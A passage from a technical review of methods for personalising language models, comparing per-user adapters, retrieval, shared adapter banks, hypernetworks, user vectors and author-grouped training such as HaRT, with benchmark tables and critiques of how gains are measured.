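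The 12.7-point gain on movies is an average over all 3,302 test questions, so people with many questions count for more. When each of the 100 users counts equally, the average gain is only 3.0 points. The averages differ because the people with the most questions also had the longest histories and gained the most. Suppose one user has 90 questions and gains 15 points, while nine others each have 10 questions and gain 1 point. The average gain is 8 points over the questions but 2.4 over the users.

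In the actual data, the eight users with 100 or more records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Some entries in the movie data belong to the same person, so the eight users may be fewer than eight people. OPPU's own rise from 47.8% to 60.0% comes from a test of the same size on users chosen in the same way, and probably depends on the same few histories.

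The researchers then ran a wrong-user control, training each person's adapter on someone else's movie history. The gain fell from 12.7 points to 1.2 over all questions, and from 3.0 to 1.0 when averaged per user. Nearly all of the overall gain therefore depended on having the right person's records, while about a third of the per-user gain came from extra practice that anyone's history could provide. A stricter control would use strangers whose histories resemble the user's.

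The per-user gain is also small compared with the gain from task training. In a separate test on 870 benchmark entries, SmolLM3-3B tagged 27.8% of films correctly when given four retrieved records. Task training on other people's records, with the same kind of retrieval, raised this to 54.7%.

### What weights store well and badly

Training an adapter seems better suited to learning a user's habits than single facts. Writing style shows in almost every sentence a user writes, so the training data contains many examples of it, whereas the user may mention an allergy only once. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared adapters with retrieval on both kinds of information, mainly using Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

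For style, Deng measured how well the model predicted unseen stories by 50 authors from the WritingPrompts collection. Adapters raised the log-probability of each token by 0.473 on average, which makes the author's actual next token about 1.6 times as likely. Five retrieved passages raised it by 0.060. The adapter did better than retrieval for all 50 authors.

In 750 blind comparisons of generated text, an LLM judge preferred the adapter's version to retrieval's 59.8% of the time, but a judge from another company preferred retrieval's slightly more often. The adapter's advantage in prediction also shrank to only 0.003 per token on another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on a user's history therefore doesn't reliably improve style.

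The test of facts used 12 questions about each of 50 invented people, whose conversation histories were written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some questions were about facts in the history, such as the city where the person lives. Others were about things the history never mentions, such as a peanut allergy, and the right answer was that the subject had not come up. With retrieval, the model was told to give that answer if the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

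| Method | Correct when the fact is present | Correct when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval with the instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter with the instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The adapter recalled more of the facts that were there. The paper's results section gives its score as 73.7%, but the introduction gives 56.3%. When a fact was missing, the adapter nearly always made up a plausible answer. This was partly due to the prompt, since adding the same instruction raised its score on absent facts from 8.7% to 53.3%.

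Retrieval's 99.0% also needs some caution, because a system that always denied having discussed the subject would score 100% on absent facts, and retrieval missed almost two-thirds of the facts that were present. But with retrieval, the model can check whether any of the passages mentions an allergy, while an adapter provides no comparable list of what the user has said. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the instruction in both prompts, retrieval's lead on absent facts grew from 45.7 to 79.0 points.

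Recalling facts and inventing them also appear to depend on some of the same weights. When Deng erased the adapter's changes to one set of attention matrices in layers 21 to 35 of the Qwen model, accuracy on absent facts rose by 33 points and accuracy on present facts fell by 20. Erasing the changes to the same kind of matrix in layers 5 to 19 changed neither score by more than 3 points.

A person's reading history is even harder to turn into a model of that person. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) collected the web pages in 150 people's Google search histories and trained an adapter on each person's pages, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million weights. An adapter raised the log-probability of its owner's unseen pages by 0.380 per token and that of other participants' pages by about 0.273. So it learned something individual, but roughly 70% of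 the improvement carried over to other people's pages.

That individual part did not help the model predict people's answers to 36 general-knowledge questions. By the study's main measure, the model's choice matched the participant's 33.7% of the time without an adapter and 32.9% with one. The adapters made the model more likely to choose correct answers, but less likely to choose the wrong answers that participants had given. Adding passages retrieved from the same pages made almost no difference. Wigbels and colleagues suggest that people forget much of what they read, so an adapter may contain information that its user doesn't remember. The small model was also a poor stand-in for the participants because, even with its adapters, it scored lower than at least three-quarters of them.

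Training on one person's records can also make a model forget skills. The adapters in that study were trained only on running text, and they did no better than chance when they had to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. In a small control test, the same adapters scored 70% to 72% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answers' wording. The model still had the knowledge but no longer followed the answer format.

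Deng saw a similar failure on LaMP's rating task after training adapters for 20 passes over at most ten reviews per user. The adapters got 31.5% of ratings right, while always giving the most common rating would have got 59.5%. About a fifth of the answers were not whole numbers from one to five; some were fractions such as "4/5", and others were off topic. Deng reports that allowing only the five valid digits raised accuracy to 100%, but this is hard to reconcile with the other results. Only 34.2% of answers were right even when odd formats were read generously, so the format can explain only part of the failure. OPPU's adapters, trained with three passes over hundreds of reviews at a much lower learning rate, reduced the rating error.

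The damage can extend to text unrelated to the user, because a LoRA adapter changes how the model processes every input. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained adapters for a model with 1.2 billion weights on facts about 20 invented users, using 1,500 training steps per fact. Loss on unrelated web text rose for 17 of the 20 users, and the average more than tripled. Such heavy training probably made the effect larger than it would be with OPPU's settings.

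Li also found that adapters recalled facts almost perfectly in response to direct questions but had trouble using them to answer indirect ones. For instance, an adapter might correctly name a user's cardiologist but fail to use that fact when the user asks where to go for a heart check-up. On the small model, which had no instruction training, adapters worsened answers to indirect questions for 85% of users. On four instruction-trained models with three to eight billion weights, adapters improved these answers on average and worsened them for at most 20% of users.

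## Sharing trained parts across users

If every user has a private adapter, storage grows with the number of users, and each adapter has only one person's records to learn from. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that, for product ratings, OPPU needs 17 megabytes of storage and about 20 minutes of training per user on one graphics card. At that rate, a million users would need 17 terabytes and 38 years on that card. *PROPER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of only 48,000 tokens per user in LaMP, compared with more than a million for training on a task. It also reports that the most active tenth of users contribute 85% of the data.

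Researchers have therefore tried to train most of the weights on many people's data and keep only a small part for each user. Depending on the method, users share finished adapters, adapters for groups of similar people, a network that generates adapters, or a network that turns histories into vectors.

### Building an adapter from other users' adapters

The method of Tan and colleagues, Per-Pcs, assembles a new user's adapter from pieces of adapters that other users have agreed to share:

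1. Turn each candidate's history into a vector, sort the vectors into 50 clusters, and pick the user with the longest history in each cluster as a sharer.
2. Train an OPPU adapter for each sharer and cut it into pieces, one for each matrix that the adapter changes.
3. Train a gate for each piece on the sharer's history. The gate is a vector that marks the inputs for which the piece is useful.
4. Run the new user's history through the model. At each layer, compare the gates with the model's internal state, keep the pieces that match best, and add them up with weights that reflect the match.

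The new user's adapter needs no training of its own, and the system need only store the list of chosen pieces and their weights. The paper reports 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation than OPPU.

For 100 randomly chosen users, Per-Pcs came close to OPPU. With Llama-2-7B and no retrieval, it raised movie tagging from 34.0% to 41.0%, compared with 46.3% for OPPU. It matched OPPU on ratings and headlines. Retrieving whole adapters from other users left movie tagging at 33.6%, so cutting the adapters into pieces helped.

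Per-Pcs did much worse for people with long histories, whose records provide more data for training a private adapter. When Sui and colleagues reran it on OPPU's test users, the movie tagging score rose only from 47.0% to 50.3%, while OPPU reached 61.9%, and the headline score barely changed.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MTA*, also train adapters for the most active user in each cluster, but they combine whole adapters. For a new user, the system finds the two most similar of these users and averages their adapters, weighted by similarity. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The system then merges the averaged adapter into the model, freezes the model, and trains a small private adapter of rank 4 on the new user's records.

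The MTA tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and people with short histories, such as 10 records for movie tags and headlines. On movie tags, the small private adapter alone scored 29.2%, the merged adapter alone 36.1%, and the two together 44.4%. On headlines, the merged adapter alone scored 0.237 in ROUGE-1, almost as high as the 0.240 for both together, while the private adapter alone scored 0.176.

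Some of the merged adapter's advantage may come from task adaptation. MTA skips the usual task training, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the task without user history, so the other users' adapters may just have taught the model how to write headlines. The movie test was also small. All its accuracies are multiples of 1/72, which suggests it had 72 questions. MTA's lead over PROPER (44.4% against 43.1%) would then be one question.

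### Group adapters with a personal correction

PROPER trains adapters in three stages, freezing the result of each before starting the next. The first stage trains an ordinary task adapter. The second trains several group adapters together with a router, a small network that sets the weight of each group adapter from the request and a learned vector for the user. A penalty discourages the router from treating all users alike. In the third stage, each user gets a private LoRA adapter, and another router reweights the group adapters to suit that adapter. The private adapter therefore only has to learn how the user differs from similar people.

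On movie tags, with Llama-2-7B and OPPU's test users, accuracy was 59.3% after the task stage, 70.1% after the group stage and 74.7% after the personal stage. The group adapters contributed 10.8 of the 15.4 points gained after task training. On headlines, most of the gain came from the personal stage, with ROUGE-1 rising from 0.193 after the task stage to 0.197 after the group stage and 0.214 after the personal stage. Scholarly titles got slightly worse at each stage.

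Much of the large lead that Zhang and colleagues report over OPPU on movie tags comes from a better starting point. Their model scored 59.3% before any personalisation, while OPPU's scored 47.8%. They list OPPU at 60.0% after personalisation.

The group stage may be more valuable for people with few records. In a test on the 100 least active users, PROPER scored 0.522 on scholarly titles, against 0.472 for OPPU, and reduced the average rating error from 0.327 to 0.303 stars. PROPER does not solve the storage problem, because every user still has a private adapter. For 100 users, these adapters hold 552 million weights, as many as OPPU's, and the group adapters add 91 million.

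### Generating an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, use one to turn a written user profile into a complete LoRA adapter. Their method, Profile-to-PEFT, has the base model summarise the user's history, adds two records retrieved for the current request, and converts this text into a vector e with an embedding model. For each matrix that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork f then computes

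(A, B) = f(e, m, l)

where m and l are learned vectors that identify the type of matrix and the layer. During training, the program generates an adapter from a user's earlier records, adds it to the language model and measures the loss on the user's later records. It then adjusts f to reduce that loss. Once f works for many users, a new user's adapter takes a single pass through the network.

The hypernetwork generated an adapter in 0.57 seconds per user, while OPPU took about 20 seconds to train one in the same test. Training the hypernetwork itself took seven and a half hours, so it saves time overall only after about 1,450 users.

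On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with randomly chosen test users, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% on the three classification tasks. OPPU averaged 56.8%, and putting the whole history in the prompt averaged 57.5% but took more than ten times as long per request. Profile-to-PEFT and OPPU differed much more on individual tasks. Profile-to-PEFT was better on movie tags (44.2% against 39.1%) and tweets, while OPPU was better on news categories (78.1% against 71.6%) and had a much smaller error on ratings.

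Much of the gain on classification did not depend on using the right person's profile. In a test on users unlike those in the training data, one adapter shared by everyone scored 53.6%, while Profile-to-PEFT scored 58.1% with the user's own profile and 57.0% with a random user's. The right profile mattered more for the writing tasks, where replacing it lowered average ROUGE-1 from 0.326 to 0.304, close to the shared adapter's 0.295.

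The variety of the training users mattered more than their number. Training on 20% of the users worked about as well as training on all of them, but drawing users from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised the F1 score on unfamiliar users from about 0.51 to 0.56.

### User vectors

A system can also give the model a user vector instead of a personal adapter. Language models turn every token into a vector before processing it, so a trained network can insert vectors that correspond to no words. A few such vectors placed before the request form a soft prompt. Persona-Plug (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) condenses a user's history into one such vector, and PERSOMA (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) compresses many records into several.

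User-LLM (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2025) can instead use cross-attention. Extra layers in the language model compare its internal state with the user's vectors, give each vector a weight, and add the weighted sum to the state. This lets the model draw on different parts of the history as it writes. In all three systems, users share the network that produces the vectors, and only the vectors differ between users. A good score does not prove that the model uses the history contained in those vectors.

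TAP-PER, the method in *Beyond Retrieval*, adds two soft prompts together. One is a set of eight vectors that the system learns for each user and reuses for every request. The other is computed afresh for each request from all the user's records. Each record gets the score

s − λₜ log(1 + Δt) − λₒ log(1 + Δn)

where s is its relevance to the request, Δt is its age, Δn is its distance from the request in the order of the history, and the two λs are learned. Records with higher scores have more influence on the soft prompt. A LoRA adapter shared by all users helps the model make use of the vectors.

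With Llama-3.1-8B and OPPU's test users, the movie-tagging score was 59.5% after task adaptation, 65.7% with the vectors computed from the users' records, and 75.1% with the learned user vectors as well. The corresponding headline scores were 0.202, 0.212 and 0.219. These users' histories were part of the training. In a separate test, the system was trained on half the users and tested on the other half without learned vectors. Movie tagging rose only from 60.7% to 62.7%, though scholarly titles improved from 0.528 to 0.575. A new user can therefore benefit at once, but most of the gain on movie tags appears to require training on that user's records.

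The learned vectors take up 1/130 as much space as an OPPU adapter, but the system also has to store a vector for every record. For 1,000 users with 500 records each, these record vectors take up 4.1 gigabytes, about half as much as OPPU's adapters for the same number of users.

### How much of an adapter is personal

In October 2026, Sui and colleagues examined what separately trained adapters have in common before designing their own method, LINEUP. They trained OPPU adapters for users in four LaMP tasks. At each matrix, they looked for output directions that many users' adapters had in common, and then tested these directions on users they had left out. If D is the change a user's adapter makes to a matrix and the columns of Q are the shared directions, the share of the change that lies along them is

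‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. This sum is the "energy" of the change. Just 32 of 4,096 possible directions captured 54% to 68% of the energy in the unseen users' adapters, compared with 0.8% for random directions.

That 54% to 68% of an adapter can still be personal, because two adapters can push the model's output in the same direction but by different amounts, or in response to different inputs. The overlap also doesn't come entirely from people having similar habits. As a control, the researchers shuffled the training examples among made-up users and trained adapters on those. Directions from these adapters still captured 38% to 54% of the energy in real users' adapters. Most of the overlap therefore comes from training on this kind of data, whoever wrote it, while keeping each person's records together adds 14 to 21 percentage points.

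The researchers next measured which of eight shared directions helped with which requests. The helpful directions were more similar for requests from the same user than for requests from different users. The average rank correlation on news categories was 0.40 within users and 0.06 between them, and on movie tags it was 0.15 and 0.01. Even so, differences between one user's own requests accounted for 83% of the variation on movie tags and 61% on news categories. Some of that variation probably arises because the requests have different right answers, since a film that needs the tag "romance" calls for a different adjustment from one that needs "violence". An OPPU adapter, by contrast, makes the same change to the weights for every request.

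A last analysis tested whether a correction computed from someone's history would also reduce the loss on that person's later requests. On average it did, even after the researchers removed the typical effect of each tag or category. Corrections from other people's histories showed no reliable benefit, even when the other person had used a similar mix of labels, so the histories did contain something individual. A few numbers could hold part of this information, since corrections limited to eight shared dimensions per layer kept 35% of the benefit on movie tags and 29% on news categories.

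### How LINEUP works

LINEUP replaces private adapters with a bank of 32 small LoRA adapters of rank 4, called factors, which it trains jointly on many users. For each request it adds up four of them:

D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄

The user's history determines which factors are candidates, and the history and the request together determine their weights. For the user who tags murderous farces "dark comedy", the history might select factors that helped with users who have similar tagging habits, and the description of the funeral parlour would then change their weights.

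A further correction covers what the factors miss. At one to three middle layers, LINEUP changes the model's internal state h to

h + Vc

where V is a matrix that all users share and c is a code of eight numbers for this user. A shared network estimates c from the history, and ten training steps on the user's records refine it. These eight numbers are all that LINEUP trains for a new user, while OPPU trains 4.19 million weights. But they are not all that LINEUP knows about the user, because it also uses a summary of the history, a vector of 256 numbers, to choose the factors.

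### The results as a staircase

The comparison below uses OPPU's long-history test users and Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023. PerFit adds a shared shift and a personal shift to the model's internal state. Ratings show the mean error in stars, and the last three columns show ROUGE-1. A dash means the researchers had no complete setup for the task.

| Method | Movie tags | News categories | Ratings | Headlines | Scholarly titles | Tweets |
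|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.2% | 35.5% | 1.342 | 0.137 | 0.156 | 0.131 |
| Task adaptation | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.477 | 0.520 |
| Retrieval | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| Per-Pcs | 50.3% | – | 0.217 | 0.187 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.518 | 0.548 |
| MTA | 52.6% | – | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.537 | – |
| OPPU | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 | 0.216 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
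| PerFit | 63.2% | 81.8% | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 | 0.222 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP has the best score in every column, but its rank is less informative than the size of its lead relative to the total improvement in the table. Retrieval, OPPU and LINEUP each start from the task-adapted model, so their rows show alternatives and their gains cannot be added together.

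On movie tags, LINEUP's accuracy is 61.3 points higher than the untrained model's. Task adaptation, which uses only other people's data, accounts for 43.8 of these points (71%), so personalisation accounts for at most 17.5 (29%). Retrieval gains 8.2 of those 17.5 points and OPPU gains 14.9, which puts LINEUP 2.6 points ahead of OPPU. On headlines, LINEUP's score is 0.085 higher than the untrained model's. Task adaptation accounts for 0.049 of that (58%), so personalisation accounts for at most 42%, and LINEUP scores 0.006 higher than OPPU.

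The personal shares are upper limits because LINEUP's factors also learn from other people's records, so some of the gain after task adaptation may come from further task adaptation rather than personalisation. The movie data also list some people more than once, so the factors may have trained on some of the test users' own films.

Each step's share of the gain also depends on the starting accuracy. The untrained model's 3.2% is below the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 tags, which suggests that it often failed to give a permitted tag. A newer model that already follows instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started much higher in the random-user test by Tan and colleagues. It tagged 34.5% of films correctly without further training, a shared adapter raised this to 38.6%, and Profile-to-PEFT reached 44.2%. The total gain was 9.7 points, and more than half of it came after the shared training.

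LINEUP's lead over OPPU was larger on some long texts. On product reviews from LongLaMP, ROUGE-1 was 0.296 after task adaptation, 0.322 with retrieval, 0.346 with OPPU and 0.402 with LINEUP. The test users again had long histories, averaging 560 reviews.

### Which parts of LINEUP matter

To find out where the gains came from, Sui and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Version | Movie tags | Scholarly titles |
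|---|---|---|
| Full LINEUP | 64.5% | 0.564 |
| Code estimated from history but not refined | 63.9% | 0.555 |
| No code | 63.4% | 0.549 |
| No code, request ignored when combining factors | 58.5% | 0.523 |
| No code, candidate factors picked at random | 49.7% | 0.492 |

Training the eight numbers on the user's records added only 0.6 points on movie tags, and the whole correction added 1.1. Most of the gain came from choosing and combining shared factors. Taking the request into account added 4.9 points, but this gain isn't necessarily from personalisation, since choosing factors by request could help with a certain kind of film for any user.

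Choosing candidates by history instead of at random improved the result by 13.7 points. This is the best evidence that LINEUP's gain depends on the user, but part of the difference may have arisen because random selection kept the factors from specialising during training. The researchers did not run a wrong-user control on the finished system.

### What happens with short histories

Sui and colleagues simulated new users by keeping only the earliest records of the same test users. The table compares one record with the full history.

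| Method | News categories, one record | News categories, all records | Headlines, one record | Headlines, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task adaptation | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Retrieval | 75.0% | 81.7% | 0.192 | 0.198 |
| OPPU | 79.3% | 80.1% | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| PerFit | 67.9% | 81.8% | 0.202 | 0.207 |
| MTA | – | – | 0.197 | 0.218 |
| LINEUP | 80.6% | 82.2% | 0.219 | 0.222 |

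On news categories, retrieval and PerFit did worse with one record per user than the task-adapted model did with none. LINEUP gained 2.3 points with one record, more than half of its full gain of 3.9. Sharing therefore seems to help when a user has few records, but these users wrote a lot and had their histories cut short, so they may differ from people who write little.

The headline-generation results make it doubtful that the gain beyond task adaptation is personal. OPPU scored 0.215 after training on one of a journalist's headlines and 0.216 after training on all of them, 270 on average. One headline may show a publication's format, but it can hardly teach a model a journalist's habits. LINEUP likewise got 0.033 of its 0.036 gain over task adaptation from one record. If only the improvement from further records counts as learning about the journalist, the personal share of the total gain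 falls from 42% to about 4%.

Longer histories help more clearly with news categories, especially rare ones. LINEUP's average F1 rose from 0.560 with one record to 0.621 with all of them. Retrieval improved more, from 0.507 to 0.594, and tied with LINEUP at 32 records.

### Storage for 1,024 users

Sui and colleagues also calculated how much storage the trained weights would need, excluding the base model. They used the settings for ratings for Per-Pcs and MTA, and the settings for news categories for the other methods.

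| Method | Shared by all users | Added per user | Total for 1,024 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes | 151 MB |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 615 MB | 0 | 615 MB |
| PerFit | 2.4 MB | 1.6 MB | 1.61 GB |
| OPPU | 12.6 MB | 8.4 MB | 8.60 GB |
| Per-Pcs | 908 MB | 16.8 MB | 18.09 GB |
| MTA | 2.00 GB | 20.0 MB | 22.47 GB |

LINEUP needs less space than OPPU once there are at least 17 users, and less than PerFit once there are at least 95. With fewer users, its large shared bank is a disadvantage.

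The figure for Per-Pcs assumes that the system saves every user's assembled adapter. If it saved only the list of pieces and their weights, as Tan and colleagues propose, the total would be little more than the shared 908 megabytes, but the system would have to rebuild each adapter when its user returned. LINEUP's 16 bytes per user exclude the history summary it needs to choose factors. Storing that summary at the same precision would take another 512 bytes per user, or about half a megabyte for all 1,024 users.

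## Training on text grouped by its author

Prompts and adapters add a person's history to a model after its general training. Developers can instead group each author's texts in time order during training, so that the model learns how a person's earlier writing relates to what they write next. A research group at Stony Brook University has argued for this approach since 2022, first using a model with about 124 million weights and later one with eight billion.

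### The argument for grouping

In ordinary training, a program shuffles the documents and the model predicts each one separately. If the same person wrote the texts W₁ and W₂, this amounts to assuming that

p(W₁, W₂) = p(W₁) × p(W₂)

which is correct only if W₁ gives no information about W₂. But someone who posts about a night shift on Monday is more likely than most people to post about being tired on Tuesday. The correct formula is

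p(W₁, W₂) = p(W₁) × p(W₂ | W₁)

Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, call the independence assumption a form of the ecological fallacy. The term usually refers to inferring something about one person, such as their taste, from a group average. It applies here because a model trained without information about authors learns an average over everybody, as if "a single universal author" had written all its texts. They argue that training should include information about the author, that this information should go beyond the groups a person belongs to, and that it should change over time, as moods and circumstances do.

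Research on identifying anonymous authors supports the premise that one person's texts depend on each other. It also suggests that a single profile may describe a person badly, because an average over everything they have written may match none of their styles well. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled the writing style of 40,000 people who wrote Reddit comments, novels, mailing-list emails or Wikipedia contributions. For each person, they chose the number of distinct styles that best fitted held-out texts. One style was enough for 21% of people, 61% needed two to four, and 18% needed five or more. Allowing for several styles made it easier to identify who wrote a new text, including with style measures designed to ignore the topic.

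### Whether prompting solves the problem

Putting W₁ in the prompt lets a model use it to predict W₂, which seems to remove the independence assumption without new training. Soni and colleagues accept that this can help with personalisation, but object that the model still has no explicit representation of which documents belong to which person. They also cite two benchmarks, LaMP and SocKET, as evidence that prompting is not enough to capture human and social context.

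LaMP supplies user histories, but its results mostly favour prompting, since retrieved records helped even FlanT5-XXL, which had no training on the task. As Richardson and colleagues point out, a fine-tuned FlanT5-base did better than FlanT5-XXL and ChatGPT, which are much larger but were not fine-tuned. This is the benchmark's evidence against prompting, but it shows only that training on the task helps. The comparison included no model trained on text grouped by author, so it doesn't show whether that kind of training would help.

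*Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?* (Choi, Pei and colleagues, 2023) introduced SocKET, a set of 58 tasks in which a model judges a text, or sometimes a pair of texts, for qualities such as humour, offensiveness, emotion, trustworthiness and politeness. The tasks include no author history. Choi, Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks have a "static, unspecified context" and that too few datasets identified the speaker to build a benchmark from them.

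SocKET measures how well a model recognises social meaning from the words alone. When prompted without examples, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.56 and FlanT5-XXL 0.55, compared with 0.32 for always giving the most common answer. DeBERTa-V3, a model with under 100 million weights, reached 0.73 after fine-tuning on each task. Some of the prompted models' errors were formatting errors, because Choi and colleagues counted any answer outside the permitted labels as wrong. The scores leave room for improvement, and an author's history might help, but SocKET doesn't test whether it would, or whether the history should go into the prompt or the training.

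### How HaRT carries a user state forward

Human language modelling, or HuLM, makes the author's earlier texts part of the prediction task. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, define it as estimating

p(wₜ,ᵢ | wₜ,₁, …, wₜ,ᵢ₋₁, U₁:ₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ,ᵢ is token i of the person's t-th text, and U₁:ₜ₋₁ is the user state, which represents their earlier texts. U could range from every word the person has written to a constant shared by everyone, which gives an ordinary language model.

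Their model, HaRT (Human-aware Recurrent Transformer), is a modified GPT-2. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, while the researchers estimated that a Twitter user's history averages more than 12,000. HaRT therefore works through the history in steps:

1. Join the person's posts in time order and cut the result into blocks of 1,024 tokens.
2. Process the first block with a starting state, an average computed from the posts of more than 500 people.
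3. Update the state from the block's output at layer 11, one of the model's last layers.
4. Feed the new state into layer 2 while processing the next block, and repeat.

The update in the third step is

Uₙ = tanh(A Uₙ₋₁ + B Hₙ)

where Hₙ is the output for block n, A and B are learned matrices, and tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. In the fourth step, the state helps determine how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. After a block about night shifts, for instance, the state could lead the model to give more weight to the word "ward" in the next one. All users share the same matrices, so a new user needs no training.

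Soni and colleagues trained HaRT on posts by 96,000 Facebook and Twitter users and tested it on 2,000 other people. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would match the model's average uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. The original GPT-2 scored 116.35, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same posts scored 48.51, and HaRT scored 26.11. On average, HaRT made the actual next token about 1.9 times as likely as the fine-tuned GPT-2 did. The improvement was similar for people who had some of their other posts in the training data, with a perplexity of 53.7 for the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 27.6 for HaRT.

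This comparison doesn't show how much the user state contributed. The fine-tuned GPT-2 processed each post separately, while HaRT also had the earlier posts in the same block as direct input. Much of the gain could come from names, topics and phrases repeated across posts, which any model given the same text could use. The researchers also ran no wrong-user control.

The results on other tasks suggest that training on grouped text can improve a model even when it later receives no history. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for identifying a tweet author's stance on a topic such as abortion or climate change, and for identifying the tweet's sentiment.

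| Model, fine-tuned on each task | Stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on single posts | 68.6 | 76.8 |
| HaRT trained without passing on the user state | 68.7 | 77.0 |
| HaRT, given no history for the task | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| HaRT, given the author's earlier tweets | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Without any history, HaRT kept 2.2 points of its 2.5-point gain on stance and more than half of its gain on sentiment, so that part of the gains can't come from knowing the particular author. Passing on the state during training still seems to have been necessary, since the version without it barely improved on GPT-2.

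The state was also a poor summary of a person. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) used vectors from several models to predict, from people's essays, how positive, energetic, empathetic and distressed they were on average. Predictions from HaRT's user state had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's own reports, compared with 0.60 for the average of HaRT's vectors for all the tokens in the essays and 0.53 for the same average from GPT-2. The state may therefore be more useful for interpreting words than for describing their author. HaRT's lead over GPT-2 may come partly from its training on social media, which this GPT-2 lacked.

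### Individual and group context

A developer could also give the model information about groups, such as the author's age. In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of context and combined them in a model called GRIT. GRIT is HaRT with an additional training task, predicting the author's age or score for openness to new ideas from the user state. The table shows correlations between predicted and true values for age and openness, and perplexity for Facebook posts.

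| Model | Context used in training | Age | Openness | Stance, F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on single posts | None | 0.839 | 0.521 | 68.6 | 36.4 |
| HaRT | Individual | 0.868 | 0.619 | 71.1 | 28.2 |
| GRIT, trained to predict age | Both | 0.890 | 0.658 | 70.8 | 31.8 |
| GRIT, trained to predict openness | Both | 0.884 | 0.643 | 70.1 | 30.3 |

The combined models did best at estimating age and openness, while HaRT did best on stance and perplexity. HaRT's perplexity gain was 22%, compared with 46% in 2022.

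Soni and colleagues conclude that tasks about a person benefit from both kinds of context, while tasks about a single text do better with individual context alone. The evidence for the claim about single texts is thin. HaRT's lead over GPT-2 on stance was not statistically significant in this study, although the 2022 paper, using a different test, had reported the same two scores as significantly different. The other single-text tasks were identifying a Trustpilot review's topic and its author's age group. The reviews had no author identities or histories, so HaRT had no individual context to use, and it beat GPT-2 by at most 0.4 points. Models trained with age-group information, which were built on BERT instead of GPT-2, came within about 1.5 points of HaRT on topics and 2.5 on age groups.

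### Three uses of history with Llama 3.1 8B

A larger model trained on far more text might not need training on grouped documents. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on eight tasks. The last column counts all of each author's texts in the data, including the ones to be labelled.

| Task | What the model predicts | Authors | Median texts per author |
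|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (Amazon) | The reviewer's rating, on five levels | 16,369 | 6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | The same | 35,025 | 6 |
| Book reviews (Amazon) | The same | 18,475 | 8 |
| Electronics reviews (Amazon) | The same | 15,026 | 9 |
| Stance (Twitter) | For, against or neutral on a topic | 2,349 | 1 |
| Sentiment (Twitter) | Positive, negative or neutral | 10,055 | 1 |
| Occupation (blogs) | One of five fields | 3,539 | 8 |
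| Age (blogs) | The blogger's age | 15,942 | 9 |

The first six are document tasks, in which the model labels one text and the history consists of the author's other texts, normally without their labels. Occupation and age are person-level tasks, in which the model sees the same blog posts with or without the "history". Without it, the model makes a prediction from each post separately and the program combines the predictions, whereas with it the model processes the posts together. A gain on these two tasks therefore comes from processing a person's texts jointly rather than from having more information about them.

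Soni and colleagues used the history in three ways. They put it in a prompt, without examples, for the instruction-trained version of Llama. They gave it to the ordinary version with its weights frozen and trained only a simple classifier on the model's output. They also trained the classifier together with a LoRA adapter for each task, shared by all authors. Each cell in the table shows the score without history and then with it. The age row shows the correlation between predicted and true age, and the other rows show F1 out of 100, with common categories counting for more.

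| Task | Prompting | Frozen model and classifier | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 61.14 → 59.70 | 57.99 → 55.06 | 66.40 → 67.52 |
| Business reviews | 59.17 → 60.34 | 65.99 → 63.37 | 70.93 → 74.36 |
| Book reviews | 60.16 → 58.63 | 59.90 → 57.80 | 65.32 → 69.22 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.72 → 61.16 | 59.06 → 57.61 | 65.26 → 68.84 |
| Stance | 68.44 → 70.35 | 64.29 → 62.96 | 71.37 → 69.09 |
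| Sentiment | 65.75 → 64.81 | 62.01 → 61.40 | 76.44 → 76.07 |
| Occupation | – → 37.09 | 47.48 → 53.59 | 52.45 → 52.28 |
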